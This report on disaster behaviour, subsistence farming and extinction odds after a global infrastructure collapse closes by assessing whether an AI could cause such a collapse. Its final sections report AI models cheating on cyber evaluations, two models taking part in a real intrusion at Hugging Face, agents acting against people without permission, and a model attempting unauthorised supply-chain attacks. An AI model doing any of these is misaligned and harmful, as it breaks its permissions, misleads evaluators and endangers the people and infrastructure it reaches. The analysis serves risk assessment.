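The US government funded much of the early research because it wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack, as Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) explain in *Metaphors Matter*. Researchers interviewed people in places that disasters had just struck. By the 1960s they had concluded that panic was not a problem, that residents did much of the search and rescue themselves, and that communities tended to set aside old quarrels.

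Field studies also found little looting. In *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (1994), the sociologist Quarantelli reported that 70 to 90 per cent of people in a stricken area typically hear stories of looting, though often not a single case occurs. Reported crime and arrests usually fall during the emergency. This could be because overstretched police record less crime, but surveys of residents did not show a rise in the number of victims either. Quarantelli limited these conclusions to rich industrial countries.

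Hurricane Katrina flooded 80 per cent of New Orleans in August 2005. Journalists reported armed gangs roaming the city, and murders and child rape in the stadium where thousands had taken shelter. The stories about the stadium later proved groundless, according to Tierney and colleagues. Within three days of the storm, the governor and the mayor responded to reports of lawlessness by telling police to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on rescue, which may have led to more deaths.

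A few weeks after Hurricane Katrina, researchers from Quarantelli's centre interviewed 64 residents, evacuees and officials in Louisiana. In *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006) found that many interviewees thought most people had behaved well. Some residents had taken trucks from a water plant and driven around handing out water.

Nobody knew how much looting there had been in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. One police officer guessed that three-quarters of looters took things they needed to survive, while an evacuee guessed that four-fifths took luxuries. Barsky and colleagues compared the 237 arrests at a temporary jail in the month after the storm with the city's 2004 average of 49 thefts and burglaries a day, and suggested that crime had fallen. This is a poor comparison, because most thefts never lead to an arrest and most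 residents had left the city. Quarantelli accepted in SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* that looting had occurred, though he thought helpful behaviour was by far the norm.

### New York in 1977 and 2003

New York's blackout of July 1977 is the best-known exception. *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978) records 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism and 1,037 fires in about 25 hours. Police made 2,931 arrests, compared with 647 on an ordinary day, and 436 officers were injured. Two civilians died. Looting and arson accounted for almost half of the blackout's cost of at least $350 million.

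Even so, few New Yorkers took part. If police caught only one looter in twenty, looters were still less than 1 per cent of the city's roughly seven million people.

The August 2003 blackout lasted about as long and also came in hot weather. Police made 850 arrests, fewer than the usual 950, and linked about 250 of them to the outage, according to The New York Sun's *Sea Change*. The city's roughly 90 excess deaths therefore occurred without a breakdown of order.

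The time of day probably affected how much looting occurred. The 2003 blackout began in the afternoon, which gave people hours of daylight to get home, while the 1977 blackout began at about 9:36 pm. But darkness cannot be the whole explanation, because an overnight blackout in November 1965 led to almost no looting.

Policing also differed between the 1977 and 2003 blackouts. In 1977 the police were in a dispute with the city and did not turn out in large numbers, according to *Why no looting during the Blackout of 2003?* (2003), a blog post summarising a Slate article. *Saturday, July 16, 1977*, a press report from that week, reported that up to 10,000 off-duty officers missed or ignored the call to report. Corwin and Miles found that 17,411 officers did report, nearly all those available, so many of them may have arrived after the looting had spread. Raymond Kelly, the police commissioner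 in 2003, told Police Magazine that he quickly sent large numbers of officers to areas where he expected trouble.

New York was also in much worse condition in 1977. It had nearly defaulted on its debts and had cut services while unemployment rose. In Bushwick, a poor part of Brooklyn, looters emptied 88 stores and 48 stores burned, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *Burning Bushwick* (2017). But the neighbourhood had already had 4,000 fires by 1975. *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) found more looting where unemployment, violent crime and distrust of the police were high, and less where neighbours had close ties.

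Wohlenberg (1982), in *Geography of Civility Revisited*, found that the number of poor people in an area accounted for half of the variation in the number of stores looted. Part of that link may reflect population size, since areas with more people tend to have more poor people and more stores.

### Maracaibo, March 2019

Maracaibo, Venezuela's second-largest city, lost power in the nationwide blackout that began on 7 March 2019. The city was still calm on the morning of 10 March, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Sack of Maracaibo* (2019). People played dominoes and cooked their meat together before it spoiled, and some grocers gave food away.

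Looting began that afternoon as food and water ran short. People first took food from bakeries and small supermarkets, then attacked ice factories, including one that had begun selling bags of ice for up to $10. One protester wanted ice only to keep a parent's insulin cold. By Monday some looters were taking toys and cradles. The manager of one shopping centre told Euronews that people had looted 105 of its 270 stores.

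A business leader estimated that looters hit about 500 businesses, according to an Associated Press report in Fox Business' *Venezuelan city devastated by looting during power outages* (2019). He said security forces stood aside or watched, but the mayor said they dispersed criminals. On Wednesday, people queued peacefully outside shops that still had food. Bloomberg's *Venezuela's Oil Capital Was Ransacked When the Lights Went Out* reported that some looting continued after power began to return.

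| | New York, 1977 | New York, 2003 | Maracaibo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of blackout | 25 hours | About a day | Up to a week |
| Start of serious looting | The first night | None | After about three days |
| Scale | 1,809 incidents | About 250 arrests | About 500 businesses |
| Police | Probably too few at first | Out quickly | Overwhelmed or stood aside |
| Conditions beforehand | Near-bankruptcy, rising unemployment | Much less crime than in 1977 | Hyperinflation, food shortages |

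The worst looting in the table happened where people were already angry or desperate and the police were weak. Looting in New York began within hours, so a long blackout was not necessary. Even combined with hunger, a long blackout was not enough to cause looting this severe. Much of Venezuela was without power for days, but business leaders said that nowhere else in the country had damage like Maracaibo's.

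People are probably also more likely to loot if they do not know when help will come. Tierney and colleagues describe how Hurricane Hugo devastated St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, in 1989. The local government almost stopped working, and survivors had no idea when anyone would reach them. Large-scale looting followed there but not in other places the storm hit. Quarantelli, who investigated, also blamed the island's high crime and its resentments over class and race, so we cannot tell from St Croix how much the uncertainty alone mattered.

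### How hunger changes sharing

During a long famine, people gradually share less. The anthropologist Robert Dirks (1980), in *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine*, reviewed accounts of many famines and described three phases, which he called alarm, resistance and exhaustion. He took the names from a theory of how the body responds to prolonged stress. Thomas, Paine and Brenton summarise what happens in each phase:

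- **Alarm:** People become more active, look for new sources of food and share more than usual. They expect their leaders to act, and most riots and rebellions happen now, while people still have the strength for them.
- **Resistance:** Sharing shrinks to close relatives or the household. People hide their stocks, call in debts and stop helping the old, the poor and the chronically ill. Theft and violence increase.
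- **Exhaustion:** Even families may stop cooperating. Some abandon children or elderly relatives, people hoard food within the home, and gangs of young people may form. Most people move as little as possible.

This pattern comes from many written accounts rather than measurements, and its timing is unknown. Thomas and colleagues warn against overgeneralising, because communities enter a famine with different resources and customs, and some sharing often survives even at the worst point.

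Accounts of how the Ik of Uganda behave in hard times conflict. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them during a period of hunger in the 1960s and portrayed them as extremely selfish. Researchers who worked with them more recently wrote in Anthropology News that the Ik report sharing more when times are particularly hard. Both accounts could be right if Turnbull saw people at a later stage of hunger.

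Organised revolt is rare among people who are already starving. Ukraine's peasants rebelled against collectivisation on a large scale in early 1930, but far less during the famine of 1933. Exhaustion was one reason, and another was that the Soviet state had already deported or shot many of those who resisted earlier.

### Crime in besieged Leningrad

Leningrad's police left unusually detailed records of crime during mass starvation. They arrested more than 2,000 people for cannibalism, making the first arrests by November 1941, about two months into the siege. Most of those arrested had eaten people who were already dead. Of about 300 people arrested in April 1942, 44 had committed murder.

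Police in besieged Leningrad recorded 1,216 murders for ration cards in the first half of 1942. In a city of about two million, that is a yearly rate of roughly 120 per 100,000 people, some twenty times the recent murder rate in the United States. But these killings equal well under 1 per cent of the roughly half a million deaths in the siege's first winter.

The records omit much of the harm people did to one another. Fraud, theft and robbery became common, and people snatched bread or ration cards from the weak, according to Times Higher Education's review of the historian Sergey Yarov's book on the siege. Losing a card usually meant death, but that death would have been counted as starvation. The Soviet government also suppressed information about the starvation until the mid-1980s, and some survivors avoided mentioning cannibalism, according to The New York Review of Books (2018).

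The siege of Leningrad is strong evidence that starving city dwellers would not mostly kill one another. It is weaker evidence about a city with no government, because Leningrad's police, courts and ration offices kept working throughout.

### When no help is coming

The reassuring findings of disaster sociology come mostly from places where help was on the way. Quarantelli acknowledged this in his SSRC essay distinguishing disasters from catastrophes. In a catastrophe, neighbouring towns cannot help because they are in trouble too, and many local officials cannot do their jobs. He thought individuals would still behave well at first but organisations would do much worse. In New Orleans, by anecdotal accounts, only about two-thirds of the police reported for duty and stayed.

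In Somalia's 2011 famine, a family's survival depended heavily on what its relatives and other connections could spare. Such private help could also fail in an infrastructure collapse, because relatives in other cities would be just as short of food.

A hostile AI might also try to deceive survivors or turn them against one another, but no field study covers this. The false reports after Katrina, the closest parallel in this section, show that misinformation can distort a rescue effort even when nobody spreads it on purpose, but they don't show how much more harm a deliberate campaign could do.

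### Stocks, repair crews and seed

Disorder would probably kill more people by interrupting supplies than by violence. *$200 million in damage after Pepsi plant, 500 business ransacked* (Business Insurance, 2019) reports that the food company Empresas Polar lost a pasta factory and 22 trucks to looters in Maracaibo. If each truck carried ten tonnes of grain a day, the 22 could have supplied about 300,000 people. If riots happen mainly early in a period of hunger, as Dirks found, they would happen while warehouses still held most of their food, when looters could destroy the most.

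Food can also stop reaching people without any violence. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), when newspapers in Bangladesh predicted crop damage from flooding in 1974, hoarding helped double the price of grain between February and June, and the poor could no longer afford it. A government could limit hoarding by rationing food, provided people trusted it to be fair.

Repair crews can work through considerable disorder, as Iraq's did in 1991. *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* lists the idea that people abandon their duties in a disaster as a common myth, but that finding comes mainly from short emergencies. Over several months, crews would keep working only if someone fed and protected their families.

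Farmers face the hardest choice, because they have to save some edible grain for seed. A wheat farmer sows roughly 150 kilograms per hectare. If the yield without fertilizer or machinery is 1.5 tonnes per hectare, seed takes a tenth of the harvest. Eating it would feed people for about five more weeks but leave them without seed for the next crop. During the siege of Leningrad, several scientists at a plant research institute starved to death while guarding a collection of edible seeds. Farmers might show the same restraint, but hungry neighbours, gangs or soldiers could still take their seed.

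## Farm and population statistics: who could feed themselves

Families who grow their own food with hand tools, saved seed and rain would lose least in an infrastructure collapse. Nobody counts them directly, so any estimate has to start from where people live, how much land they farm and how much of their harvest they eat.

### How many people live on farms

UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* puts 45 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people in cities, 36 per cent in towns and only 19 per cent, or about 1.6 billion, in rural areas. Under countries' own definitions, 42 per cent are rural, mainly because governments in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa classify many of UN DESA's towns as villages. A family in such a place may live within walking distance of its fields.

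According to the World Bank (2026), 655 million people have no electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. This figure is a poor substitute for a count of people who could feed themselves, because some of these people live in city slums and buy their food, while many more people have an electric light at home but farm by hand. Two billion people cook with polluting fuels, and those who burn wood or dung could keep cooking without power or bottled gas.

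Farm counts are more useful. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021), in *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, counted more than 608 million farms. About 510 million have less than two hectares, and 70 per cent of all farms have less than one. An FAO estimate cited by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez puts about two billion people in 475 million small farm households, or 4.2 per household. At that household size, about 2.1 billion people live on farms under two hectares and 2.6 billion on farms of any size. Both numbers exceed UN DESA's count of 1.6 billion rural people, so hundreds of millions of people in farm households must live in places it classifies as towns.

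### What small farms grow

On average, small farms could feed the people who live on them even after losing half their harvest. Our World in Data's *Smallholders produce one-third of the world's food* (2021) reports an estimate by Vincent Ricciardi and colleagues that farms under two hectares grow 29 per cent of the world's crop calories. About 26 per cent of people live on these farms, so the farms grow about 6,700 kcal per resident per day, slightly more than the world average of 5,935. Half of that is 3,350 kcal, well above the average need of 2,353.

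Lowder and colleagues estimate that small farms produce about 35 per cent of the world's food, measured by value. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, defends a figure of about 70 per cent in *Small scale farmers and peasants still feed the world* (2022). Our World in Data attributes such high figures largely to confusion between small farms and family farms, which can be very large. FAO's *Small family farmers produce a third of the world's food* (2021) reports that the share ranges from 80 per cent in China to the low single digits in some other countries.

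Averages are misleading here because so many farms are tiny. The next table shows how much a family of four could eat from half a hectare planted entirely with cereals once a year. The yields, for 2012 to 2014, come from *Agriculture in Africa*. The predicted losses are the crop model's averages, 26 per cent for Africa and 32 per cent for Asia.

| Region | Cereal yield (tonnes per hectare) | Food now (kcal per person per day) | After the predicted loss | After a 60% loss |
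|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.5 | 1,800 | 1,330 | 720 |
| South Asia | 3.1 | 3,700 | 2,530 | 1,490 |
| China | 5.9 | 7,100 | 4,800 | 2,830 |

Half a hectare at African yields cannot feed four people even today. A full hectare can, and after the predicted loss it would still provide about 2,660 kcal per person a day. Chinese farmers use far more fertilizer and would lose much more grain per hectare, but they start with a much larger surplus. The farmers who depend least on industry are therefore not always the best placed to survive without it.

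African farmers have few industrial inputs to lose. *Can improved agricultural technologies spur a green revolution in Africa?* puts fertilizer use in sub-Saharan Africa at 15 kilograms per hectare, against a world average of 124, and describes improved seed use as low overall. In the six African countries covered by *Agricultural intensification*, farmers irrigate only 4.4 per cent of their land. In India, Pakistan and northern China, tens of millions of farmers water their crops from wells with electric or diesel pumps, and some would lose most of their dry-season crop if the pumps stopped.

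### How many farmers buy food

Very few small farmers live entirely on what they grow. *Drivers of household food availability in sub-Saharan Africa based on big data* (Frelat, Lopez-Ridaura and colleagues, 2016) combined surveys of more than 13,000 farm households in 17 countries. Only 4 per cent of the households sold nothing, and almost 80 per cent could not meet their calorie needs from the home-grown crops they ate. *Food Sourcing and Diets*, which covers 1.1 million households in 45 poor and middle-income countries, found that markets are the main source of food even for poor rural families who farm largely for themselves.

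Both findings probably overstate how much these families depend on markets. Many households sell grain that they could keep and eat in an emergency. *Food Sourcing and Diets* also counts kinds of food, not calories, so a family that grows all its maize but buys oil, fish and vegetables appears to buy most of its diet. Even by that measure, the poorest third of rural households in Angola grow at least some of their own supply for 71 per cent of the food groups they eat, according to the study's Supplementary Information. The share is 56 per cent in Ethiopia but only 15 per cent in India.

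In *Small farms and development in sub-Saharan Africa*, Giller, Delaune and colleagues (2021) more usefully measured whether everything a farm produced, including what the family sold, contained enough calories for the household. In farming areas of Ethiopia, Tanzania, Ghana and Malawi, only 42 to 53 per cent of households reached that level. This range may assume better yields than farmers now get, in which case the present share is lower. The researchers chose their sites for contrast, so the results may not be typical of Africa, let alone Asia.

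### A low and a high estimate

A low estimate can start from the 20 per cent of households in the African surveys that already meet their needs from their own crops. Their harvests would shrink without industrial inputs, but they could make up for it by keeping the food they now sell. A high estimate assumes that farm families keep their whole harvest and villages share it, so everyone living on a farm could eat.

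Farm counts mostly leave out communal grazing land and people who only fish. By common estimates there are 200 million or more herders (pastoralists), and around 50 million people fish for their own households for at least part of the year. A few million people still get much of their food by hunting and gathering. Not all of these people could feed themselves without outside supplies, since most herders trade animals for grain and many fishers use petrol engines.

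| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People on farms | 2.1 billion, on farms under two hectares | 2.6 billion, on all farms |
| Share who could feed themselves | 20% | 100%, with sharing |
| Farm residents who could eat | 0.43 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Herders, fishers and foragers | 0.05 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Total | 0.48 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Share of humanity | 6% | 35% |

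If half the people on small farms could feed themselves, roughly as in the four African areas Giller and colleagues studied, the total would be a little over a billion, or about one person in eight. This is the most reasonable single figure, though it assumes the same share holds in Asia, where most small farmers live.

Uncontacted peoples don't depend on the systems that would collapse, but they barely affect these totals. There are perhaps 100 to 200 such groups, mostly in the Amazon, and together they probably number no more than tens of thousands of people.

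The remaining seven in eight people would not all die, but they would need food from someone else's land.

### Who would die first

Deaths would begin where several necessities fail together. In a July blackout, people in Kuwait City would lose cooling and drinking water within days, and the country grows very little food. In a January blackout, the Siberian mining city of Norilsk would lose its heating, and it has no farmland nearby and no large towns within walking distance. People in a mild farming region with rivers would have months to adapt.

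Large cities would run short of food sooner than small ones because their food has to come from farther away. At 1.5 tonnes of cereals per hectare, one hectare feeds about five people. A city of 250,000 therefore needs about 500 square kilometres of cropland, which would fit within 13 kilometres of the centre, close enough for people to bring the harvest in by handcart. Dhaka, with 37 million people, would need 74,000 square kilometres. That is half the area of Bangladesh, which has well over 100 million other people to feed.

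Of the world's 12,000 cities, 81 per cent have fewer than 250,000 people, according to UN DESA. But 33 have ten million or more, and 19 of those are in Asia. In countries that import much of their grain, even small cities would be in danger once stocks ran out.

Most disasters kill more people in poor countries than in rich ones. A long infrastructure collapse could partly reverse this, because rich countries have more patients on dialysis and insulin, more homes that need powered heating, and far fewer people who know how to farm by hand. Within any city, though, poor people would probably die sooner than their richer neighbours, who have more food at home and are more likely to own a car.

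### Dangers in the countryside

People who can feed themselves today might not be able to after millions of others arrive. There are about 2.4 city dwellers for every rural resident. If a fifth of the city dwellers reached the countryside, villages would have almost 50% more people to feed. A family with 2,660 kcal per person per day would have about 1,800 each if they shared equally with the newcomers. The newcomers could help dig and weed, but their work would not produce food until the next harvest, and they might bring typhoid or cholera.

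Soldiers or gangs could also take the harvest, as Soviet officials took grain from Ukraine's peasants before the famine of 1933. Distance from roads and cities might be a village's best protection, but remote villages are often poor and have thin soils.

Rural people also depend on medicines made elsewhere. Around 30 million people, most of them in Africa, take drugs that control HIV. Without treatment, most would develop AIDS and die over the following years. Malaria already kills about 600,000 people a year, mainly young African children, and would kill more without drugs and new bed nets.

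Drought would be much more dangerous without traders or food aid. If crops fail badly in a district one year in ten, a family there has only a 59 per cent chance of avoiding such a failure for five years. Herders could still move their animals to find pasture, unless the drought covered the whole region or armed groups blocked the way.

### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the loss of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months. She considered three starting points.

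| Case | Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion | No physical damage or climate change | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 2 | 90% | 800 million | Damaged infrastructure and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 3 | 99.99% | 800,000 | As in case 2, possibly with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

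An infrastructure collapse would differ from all three cases, because everyone would be alive when it began and the climate would not change. Case 1 is the closest. Rodriguez doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere in that case. If it did, she expected fighting over supplies to reduce four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. Elsewhere in the analysis, she allowed for hundreds of millions of long-term survivors, or even a few billion.

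The lower range is hard to defend because it implies fewer survivors than the 480 million people who, on the low estimate, could already feed themselves. One commenter on her post also strongly disagreed with it, arguing that survivors would farm as Europeans did before industrialization, with ploughs, crop rotation and potatoes, instead of living as hunter-gatherers. Another replied that this would need a very rapid increase in hand tools, carts and wells, and that fear of disease could stop people from cooperating in large groups. That fear would be weaker if the disaster had not begun with a pandemic.

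Rodriguez also considered evidence that survival skills are harder to learn than they seem. Well-equipped European explorers starved in the Arctic, Australia and Florida, where local people knew how to survive. But subsistence farmers already know their land, and other survivors could learn from them or from books.

Rodriguez's estimate of one to two billion subsistence farmers is too high, at least if it means people who live mainly on what they grow. It rests on the share of people who earn their income from agriculture and on the FAO count of people in small farm households, but most small farmers in the African surveys sold part of their crop and bought some of their food. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, went further, writing that two billion people practise subsistence farming. But Rodriguez's argument depends on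 far fewer people. She assumed that at least 10 per cent of subsistence farmers could carry on, and concluded that more than 50 million people would very likely have the skills and resources to survive.

### The grace period

Rodriguez expected other survivors to live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. She called this the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Its length depends on how many people share the supplies. Food that would last eight billion people four months would last 800 million people more than three years, if it did not spoil and they could reach it.

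She calculated that the supplies would feed billions of people for several months to a year, or hundreds of millions for up to a decade or more. But in the 2021 interview with Wiblin, she said that if half of humanity died, the remaining food would last less than a week, or a week or two for grain. This is hard to reconcile with world food reserves of four to seven months, which would last half as many people twice as long.

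The grace period after an infrastructure collapse would be shorter than in any of her cases because everyone would start eating the stocks at once. Those who died early would leave food for the rest, but mostly in cities and warehouses, which might be far from the survivors. A farming village would need the grace period least, since it would already have seed, tools and people who know how to use them.

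### The chance that every group dies

Rodriguez took the minimum number of people needed to rebuild the population as 100 to 1,000. She then asked how likely it is that every surviving group dies out. If each group has the same chance *p* of dying out, and one group's fate does not affect another's, the chance that all *n* groups die out is:

chance of extinction = *p*ⁿ

In case 3, 800,000 survivors could form 800 groups of 1,000. If each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Fewer, larger groups make extinction more likely if the risk to each stays the same. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45 per cent. Rodriguez thought 99 per cent was far too pessimistic for groups that large. If each group's risk is 90 per cent, the chance of extinction drops to about 1 in 5,000.

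Her example for case 2 mistakenly uses 800 groups again, this time of 100,000 people each, which makes only 80 million survivors. The 800 million people in case 2 would form 8,000 such groups, and the chance that all of them died out would be practically zero.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that groups fail independently. Suppose nobody knows how harsh conditions will be, and there is an even chance that each group's risk is 98.1 per cent or 99.9 per cent. The average is still 99 per cent, but the chance that all 800 groups die out rises to about 22 per cent, because in the harsher case they would all die out about 45 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent chance of a single shock that killed every group would also put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or more, however many groups there were.

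Rodriguez acknowledged that groups would share some dangers, including a changed climate and the distrust left by the disaster. She argued that distance would still protect them from one another's droughts, storms and epidemics. David Denkenberger of ALLFED, whom she cited in support, appears to have replied in the comments that he did not expect extinction but thought its probability was not negligible.

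A global infrastructure collapse would be a shared shock, but it would harm groups very unequally. It would do little to a village that had never had piped water or a power line. Nuclear power stations could melt down if their backup systems failed. Rodriguez guessed that this would not happen on a large scale, and noted that places such as Australia, which has only one reactor, would remain largely uncontaminated even if it did.

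There would also be many more than 800 groups. The low estimate of 480 million self-feeding people would fill 480,000 villages of 1,000. If each village had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, an average of 4,800 would survive, with 4.8 million people. Whether the villages fail independently affects the chance that none survives, but not this average.

### An adversary that looks for survivors

A hostile AI that kept searching for survivors would break the independence assumption. Villages a continent apart do not share a drought, but the AI could learn from attacking one and use the same method on the next. Hiding, moving or splitting into smaller groups might help, but the formula could no longer be used to estimate by how much.

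Finding everyone would be difficult, and the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer gave humanity's wide dispersal as one reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction. One commenter on Rodriguez's post thought most of the extinction risk from a future war would come from much larger arsenals, including drones that hunt survivors. An AI that destroyed 99.9 per cent of the 480,000 villages would still have 480 left to find. By that stage, weapons or disease would have replaced the loss of power, food and water as the main cause of death.

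## Incidents and tests: whether an AI could cause a collapse and prolong it

Almost every estimate of mass death from infrastructure collapse assumes a power failure that covers at least one country and lasts for weeks or months. No known cyberattack has caused an outage close to that size or length. But humans carried out the known attacks on power grids, and AI models became much better at breaking into computers during 2026, so past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones than they were a year ago.

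### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, in some areas for up to six hours. *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes it as the first confirmed cyberattack to take down energy infrastructure. American officials later interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports that hackers also got into the systems of three other organisations but didn't disrupt their work. The American government blames the Russian state.

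A customer is usually a household or a business, so perhaps 560,000 people lost power, a little over 1 per cent of Ukrainians. Six hours without power would have killed about one of them at the rate of extra deaths estimated for Spain's 2025 blackout, about 9 per million people per day.

Part of Kyiv lost power around midnight on a December weekend a year later. Engineers began restoring it within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. A University of Plymouth blog says the head of the national grid company was "99 percent" certain that the outage was a deliberate attack. The blog says in one passage that 100,000 to 200,000 people were affected and in another that a fifth of the city was, which would be nearly 600,000 people. The lower figure may count customers instead of people.

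Power returned quickly both times because the attackers had switched it off without wrecking the lines and heavy equipment, so staff could switch it back on by hand. CISA's team judged that the 2015 attackers had also tried to hinder the recovery. They did lasting damage to the companies' computers, and two months later all three companies were still working under constraints. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of a report by the body that sets reliability standards for the American grid, the attackers had spent about six months preparing the attack, which cut power for six hours.

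Running a grid by hand takes more people than running it by computer. They have to know the equipment, live near it, and have vehicles, fuel and some way to talk to one another. Three regional companies in Ukraine found enough of these workers for two months while the rest of the country worked normally. A whole country might struggle to find enough after its fuel and telephones failed, and one that automated its grid long ago may have few staff who remember how to run it by hand.

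### Poland, December 2025

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hit more targets but had less effect. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program, and nobody lost heat.

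CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped a turbine there, but the operators reacted promptly and the heating stayed on. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

At the death rate seen in Texas in 2021, 22 per million people per day, a week without heating would have killed about 77 people out of half a million. The toll could be two or three times higher if most of the plant's customers are households rather than individuals. Even a successful attack would therefore have killed far fewer people than a hard winter does.

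The outages in Ukraine may have been short because the attackers wanted them to be. A government can frighten people in a neighbouring country by cutting off their power for an evening, without starting a wider war. Because the attackers may have held back, the Ukrainian cases are poor evidence of the most that a cyberattack could do. Restraint does not explain the result in Poland, where CERT Polska judged that the attackers' aim was purely destructive.

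In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the computer networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers have not so far used this access to disrupt services, but the agencies believed they were preparing to do so in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. The warning is good evidence that skilled intruders can stay hidden for years, but it doesn't show how long an outage they could cause.

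Accidents and storms have done much more than cyberattacks, though never on the scale of a lasting national collapse.

| Event | Cause | People without power | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 560,000 | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Cyberattack | 100,000–600,000 | 1¼ hours |
| Poland, 2025 | Cyberattack | None | None |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Technical failure | About 55 million | About 10 hours |
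| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | 3.3 million | 84 days on average |

A two-week blackout of all Ukraine would have cut off about 77 times as many people as the 2015 attack did, for 56 times as long, which is more than 4,000 times as much lost service.

### What AI models do in tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of computer-security tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

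Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did so well that the tests could barely measure them. The six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also asks models to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. One simulation, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview failed it at first. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

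These simulations are much easier than a real attack because the networks were small and had no defenders, and the models began with access to them. AISI wrote that its evidence did not show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

Later models are stronger. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it classed as reaching the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attack on many companies would require this kind of skill, but being able to break into a computer is different from being able to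 keep a city without power.

### Restricted models and real intrusions

Both companies limit who can use these abilities. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced security functions to a group of testers first and expand defensive use later. Anthropic supplies one model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

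Such limits may only delay wider access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while closed models are available only through the companies that run them. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That result does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

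Limits on customers also can't stop a model that acts without a customer. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had played a part in breaking into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. It then paused the training of new models for two weeks, further isolated its test environments and deactivated one of the two models.

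In an incident at AISI, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine security test. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

The Hugging Face break-in partly settles the doubt AISI raised about real-world systems, since an AI got into a working company's computers and went unnoticed for days. The break-in did not stop a physical service, and neither the laboratories nor AISI has reported an AI cutting off electricity, water or fuel on working infrastructure.

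### Whether AI could make an outage wider

The human attackers in 2015 took six months to prepare their attack on three companies. Copies of one AI could prepare attacks on hundreds of companies at once and carry them all out on the same day. If Holden Karnofsky's reasoning about computing power is roughly right, a shortage of skilled attackers would no longer limit how large a blackout could be.

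An attack that works on one power company may fail on the next, because companies have different equipment, software and layouts. How much this limits the damage depends on how different they are. Suppose an AI attacks 20 power companies and has a 30 per cent chance of success at each, the same rate as in the Cooling Tower test. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at six companies on average, and the chance that it succeeds at all 20 is 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion. If all 20 share a single weakness, the chance that it succeeds at all of them could be as high as 30 per cent.

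Real companies fall between those two cases. CERT Polska found that the weakness behind the attack on the smaller heating plant was common in Poland and, to the best of its knowledge, widespread abroad. An attacker might not need to get past every company's defences, because one failure can cause others. In 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power almost everywhere without an attack.

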